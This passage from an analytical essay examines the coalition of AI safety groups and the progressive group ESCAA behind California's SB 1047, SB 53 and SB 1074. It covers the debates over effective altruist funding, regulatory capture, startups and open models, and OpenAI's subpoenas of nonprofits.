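ESCAA's main new bill with Wiener was SB 1074, the BASED Act, which he launched on 18 March 2026. Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026) explains that the bill would have stopped the largest platforms from manipulating search results or otherwise favouring their own products, and from using sellers' private data to build competing products. A companion bill, AB 1776, would extend state antitrust law, which now covers only combinations of two or more parties, to the conduct of a single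 dominant firm.

SB 1074 would have applied to platforms with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States and an owner worth $1 trillion or more. Committee staff expected it to reach only Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Until 2030, it would have measured an owner's worth only by stock market value, which left out privately held AI laboratories. The bill covered AI as a sales channel, barring platforms from designing chatbots or shopping assistants that systematically steered customers towards the platforms' own products.

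The other sponsor was Y Combinator, a startup incubator that Fortune (2024) had listed among the critics of SB 1047. Garry Tan, its chief executive, said in Wiener's announcement that the bill would stop a platform that "uses its control over the pipes to bury rivals". Y Combinator backs startups, which stood to gain from open platforms, and ESCAA wanted to weaken the gatekeepers, so the two could work together on the bill without agreeing about biological weapons.

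Opponents, including Google and the California Chamber of Commerce, said rivals would threaten lawsuits to extract settlements, and that a similar European law had delayed products. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 8 to 1, according to Economic Security California Action. On 20 April it stalled in the Senate's privacy committee on a 3–3 vote, Axios reported in *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). The committee granted reconsideration, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *SB 1074* (2026), so it could have voted again. "David lost this round to Goliath", Olle said in Economic Security California Action's *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing* (2026), and she promised to come back.

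### The safety groups' bills in 2026

The Judiciary Committee's staff counted more than 275 organisations and businesses in support of SB 1074. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety were not among the supporters or the opponents.

Encode supported SB 1119, a bill to protect children who use chatbots. According to a California Legislature analysis, recent cases of users harming themselves had made the problem more urgent. The bill required yearly independent audits and let injured children sue. It had no outside sponsor, so Encode was only a supporter. Still, a group that had warned of attacks on the power grid was now working on a harm that was already happening, which gives some support to Revanur's "false choice" argument. The sponsors of SB 53 did not reunite on SB 1119 or SB 1074, and it is unclear whether they did on any other California bill in 2026.

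The Secure AI Project stayed closer to the original subject, but in Illinois. Its representative Scott Weiser argued in NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues” this session* (2026) for "rules of the road" in SB 315, a state bill on frontier AI safety. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the legislature largely modelled it on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it is the first state AI law to require independent auditors. California's legislature had cut the audit requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier.

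## How did critics, industry and allies describe the alliance?

Most people who argued publicly about SB 1047 treated it as the AI safety movement's bill and rarely mentioned ESCAA. Critics said that effective altruists had written it, that it would protect the biggest AI companies, or that it would ruin startups and open models. The debate over whether safety advocates should work with the left came mostly after the veto, even though a progressive group had been their co-sponsor since February.

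### Effective altruism and the sponsors' funding

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. While SB 1047 was before the Assembly, Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, made the fullest case that it was the movement's bill. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" and had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he described as the movement's "money arm".

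Ball also found a connection through housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more homebuilding, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored a housing bill by Wiener that became law in 2021.

Garry Tan of Y Combinator made the same charge. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he wrote "EA just doing EA things" in reply to a list of organisations that supported the bill and had ties to the effective altruism (EA) movement.

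This is partly right. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, lists 38 supporters besides the sponsors. Most are AI safety groups, small technology companies or investors. An ironworkers' council and the Californian network of Indivisible, a progressive activist group, are among the few exceptions. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that his former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, using a pitch she had worked out in the car, and heard a few months later that the senator had taken it to heart.

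But Ball names only one of the three sponsors and does not mention CalCompute. Wiener had published his outline before he recruited the Center, so "in all but name" is an overstatement. The housing grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy agreed about housing, but they are weak evidence about AI. The $10 million matters more because it helped build an organisation with the staff and expertise to work on a bill, though it does not show who wrote which clause.

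Ball's most specific point was that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill became law. After Pirate Wires, which ran Ball's article, reported on the startup, Hendrycks announced that he would divest.

Much less is known about the other sponsors' money. An OpenAI executive complained in 2025 that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and Encode answered only that Elon Musk was not a donor. It is unclear who paid for ESCAA's or the Secure AI Project's work on the bills. Neither Ball nor Tan asked about ESCAA's donors, perhaps because a progressive economic group did not fit their story.

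Ball also wrote that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed the bill, but polls suggest the public did not. According to Alexander, opponents first released a poll with wording slanted against the bill. Supporters then worked with opponents on wording that both considered fair, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Alexander reports strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

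The joint poll deserves more weight because opponents helped word it. Still, many respondents were probably hearing about the bill for the first time, and they could like a short description of it without sharing the movement's fears. The result also doesn't show what they thought of CalCompute.

### Regulatory capture

Goldman reports a worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. The worry is that rules on AI would help a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, at the expense of competition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had aroused suspicion in 2023 by asking Congress for regulation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players" because the bill treated models built on existing ones more favourably than new ones.

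The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes letters in which Meta said the bill would deter innovation and Google said it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security and belonged with the federal government, Lovely reports. A Microsoft lobbyist told him that the company was neutral but preferred a national law.

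Alexander thought this opposition proved the capture theory "exactly wrong". The opposition is strong evidence that the companies did not want the bill, but it doesn't quite settle whether the bill would have helped them, since a company can dislike a rule that hurts it but hurts its smaller rivals more. SB 1047's thresholds exempted most small rivals, however, so any advantage could only have been over other developers of very expensive models.

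Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that it was too early for this kind of regulation and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. In July the company offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it. After the legislature made some of those changes, Anthropic gave what *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) calls "measured support", and said serious misuse might be only one to three years away. Anthropic had therefore helped to soften a bill that would regulate it, which is the kind of influence people worry about, but it did so publicly and still accepted new legal duties.

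ESCAA's part in the bill also counts against the capture theory. In its letter to the Senate committee, ESCAA called AI "inarguably among America's most concentrated markets". It named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the companies that controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and said their investments let them offer better deals to some competitors than to others. The bill required these companies to publish their prices, which a bill written for them is unlikely to have done.

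One supporter, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, warned of capture because SB 1047 let the state accept private donations for CalCompute. The donations would probably come from the large companies that the bill regulated, so the institute asked for limits on donors' influence. SB 53 still allows donations if the University of California hosts the cluster. The warning has become more relevant because the state has not yet funded the project.

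### Startups, open models and CalCompute

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the loudest campaign against SB 1047. In an open letter, it said the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses. More than 130 startup founders signed another letter, circulated by Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener disputed this. The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, which meant lying to the state about a model's design or testing.

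A coalition of trade associations argued that the March 2024 version of the bill created a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to judge a model safe before training it but could not test a model that did not yet exist. Committee staff replied that the bill only required the developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. If it could not, which staff thought likely, it could still train the model under safeguards. Staff agreed with opponents that some of the wording was too vague.

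Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who later co-led Newsom's expert group, objected to the shutdown requirement. She argued that people would not build on an open model if its developer might have to switch it off, and that academic research would suffer most. Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control. Lovely points out that a16z had invested in Li's AI startup and that her article in Fortune did not mention the investment. Her motives do not affect the merits of her argument, but readers should have been told about the investment.

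Zoe Lofgren thought the bill was premature because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wanted legislators to deal with demonstrable harms such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener answered that other bills covered many of those harms.

The sponsors answered critics mainly by pointing to the cost of the models covered. Encode Justice told the Senate committee that these models would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist. Wiener said the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. At the time, however, the $100 million was only an estimate. The March 2024 text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform about as well. As training became cheaper, the second test could have brought in much smaller companies. Critics were right to object to it, and the cost threshold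 Wiener later added was a real concession.

A cost threshold doesn't fully answer the objection about open models. Most startups don't train frontier models, but many build on free ones, and Meta argued that developers would stop releasing those if they might be liable for what others did with them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who supported SB 1047, replied that an open model can do irreversible harm. He may be right, and that would be a reason to accept fewer open models, but it doesn't rebut Meta's prediction that fewer would be released. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody found out how Meta would have behaved.

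Alexander looked for signs of the predicted damage in share prices. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance. If investors had expected it to devastate the industry, the veto should have pushed AI stocks up. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average, roughly as much as the Nasdaq. This counts against the most extreme predictions for large companies, but is much weaker evidence about startups and open-source projects.

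Opponents said little about CalCompute, ESCAA's main interest. The Chamber of Progress commended it in the same letter that opposed the rest of the bill. In the passages that committee staff quote, the other trade associations criticise the safety rules and the lack of a national standard, but do not mention the public cluster or the pricing rules. After the veto, Ball listed public computing among the bill's major provisions and remarked that only liability had received much public debate.

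### The "unholy alliance"

The day after the veto, Ball advised the safety movement in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked whether people worried about existential risk should join "a popular front" for a much broader AI bill that also covered the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethicists. Ball thought this might work politically but feared it would make AI safety "just another generic left-wing cause".

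Ball cited Encode Justice, which had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047. He wrote that some of them did not believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He warned against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, and suggested smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency, which he thought people on both sides could support.

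Alexander replied that "coalition politics doesn't require perfect agreement". He argued that the United States had allied with the Soviet Union to defeat the Nazis and had stayed capitalist and democratic. He was willing to compare what Ball and the socialists each had to offer. But he doubted that Ball could bring anyone with him, since SB 1047's supporters had already weakened the bill and the big technology companies had ignored the concessions.

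Alexander wrote that before the campaign he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never accept such an alliance. But ESCAA had accepted one by February 2024, and Alexander knew this, joking in the same post that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". Neither he nor Ball cited ESCAA in this argument, although it was the best example available, having worked with the safety groups for months without either side adopting the other's beliefs.

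Sympathetic articles in the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs changed Alexander's mind. The Jacobin article is weaker evidence of a change on the left because Lovely wrote it and, as Alexander admits, Lovely is an effective altruist. In The Nation, Lovely had described the fight as AI's capitalists defending their interests against "a coalition of civil society groups, workers, and the broader public". This description suits ESCAA best because it makes corporate power the central issue. But there was money on both sides of SB 1047. Musk, several small AI companies and venture funds, and eventually Anthropic supported the bill, while some of its best-known opponents were academics.

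SB 53 partly followed Ball's advice. It was a smaller bill about transparency and whistleblowers, but it still had a broad coalition, with ESCAA as a co-sponsor and support from large unions.

The argument has continued in 2026. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that AI safety cannot match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power". John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, wants advocates to seek out people worried about their children or data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He fears that a movement for everything, an "omnicause", would drop existential risk, and that the field would lose its credibility with experts if a popular campaign were run badly.

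One example of the credibility problem is Sherman, whom the Center for AI Safety hired to run its public engagement. The center parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

The California bills are some evidence against Leicht's other fear. SB 53 lost its audits and much of its whistleblower protection because industry objected, and there is no sign that ESCAA asked for cuts to make room for CalCompute. But ESCAA was an easy partner because it wanted a separate section of the bill that few people opposed. A campaign to stop data centres would probably strain an alliance much more.

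### SB 53 and the subpoenas

Opposition to SB 53 was milder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists no AI developer among the opponents. The list of supporters was much broader than the April 2024 list for SB 1047 and included the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, the University of California and several groups for parents and children.

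| Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave measured support | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for exemptions, but denied opposing it |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Not on the committee's lists |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed, but praised CalCompute | Opposed |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |

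The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group wrote jointly that they appreciated the recent amendments but still objected to the penalties, the reporting deadlines and the special whistleblower rules. They also complained that the bill left out small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm could build a risky model. A year earlier, a16z and Y Combinator had campaigned against SB 1047 on behalf of small companies.

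Anthropic said in its letter of support that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalise what it and many other developers already did. It argued that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. This slightly strengthens the capture theory, because a company loses little by supporting a law that it already follows and that binds its rivals too. However, the law exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The complaint that industry weakened the bill has better support. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after lobbying by technology companies.

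Allies described SB 53 as both a public computing bill and an AI safety bill. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the chief executive of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, said the bill "democratizes AI, safeguards the public". Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), which usually put public computing first, called the signing the end of "a multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety" in its victory statement.

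In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) compared AI regulation in California to burdening the state's aerospace industry during the Space Race. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a European code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. The final bill has a stricter version that lets the state accept federal rules only if they are at least as strong as its own.

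That same month, while the legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode received one too. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure and its original non-profit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill to accuse OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

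Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of requests and replied that the company wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, transcribed all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Most concern Musk, Meta or OpenAI's restructuring, but one is for every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates, and another is for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

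Kwon said lawyers normally start with broad language and narrow it in negotiation, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. The questions about Musk were reasonable, given Encode's brief in his case. The request for everything about SB 53 is much harder to justify because it would have covered an opponent's private discussions of a bill OpenAI was trying to change. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said Musk did not fund it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

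OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). There is no sign that ESCAA was one of them. Encode and two other recipients, the Midas Project and CANI, had all criticised OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI therefore probably targeted Encode more for this criticism than for sponsoring SB 53, although it also used the subpoena to ask about the bill.
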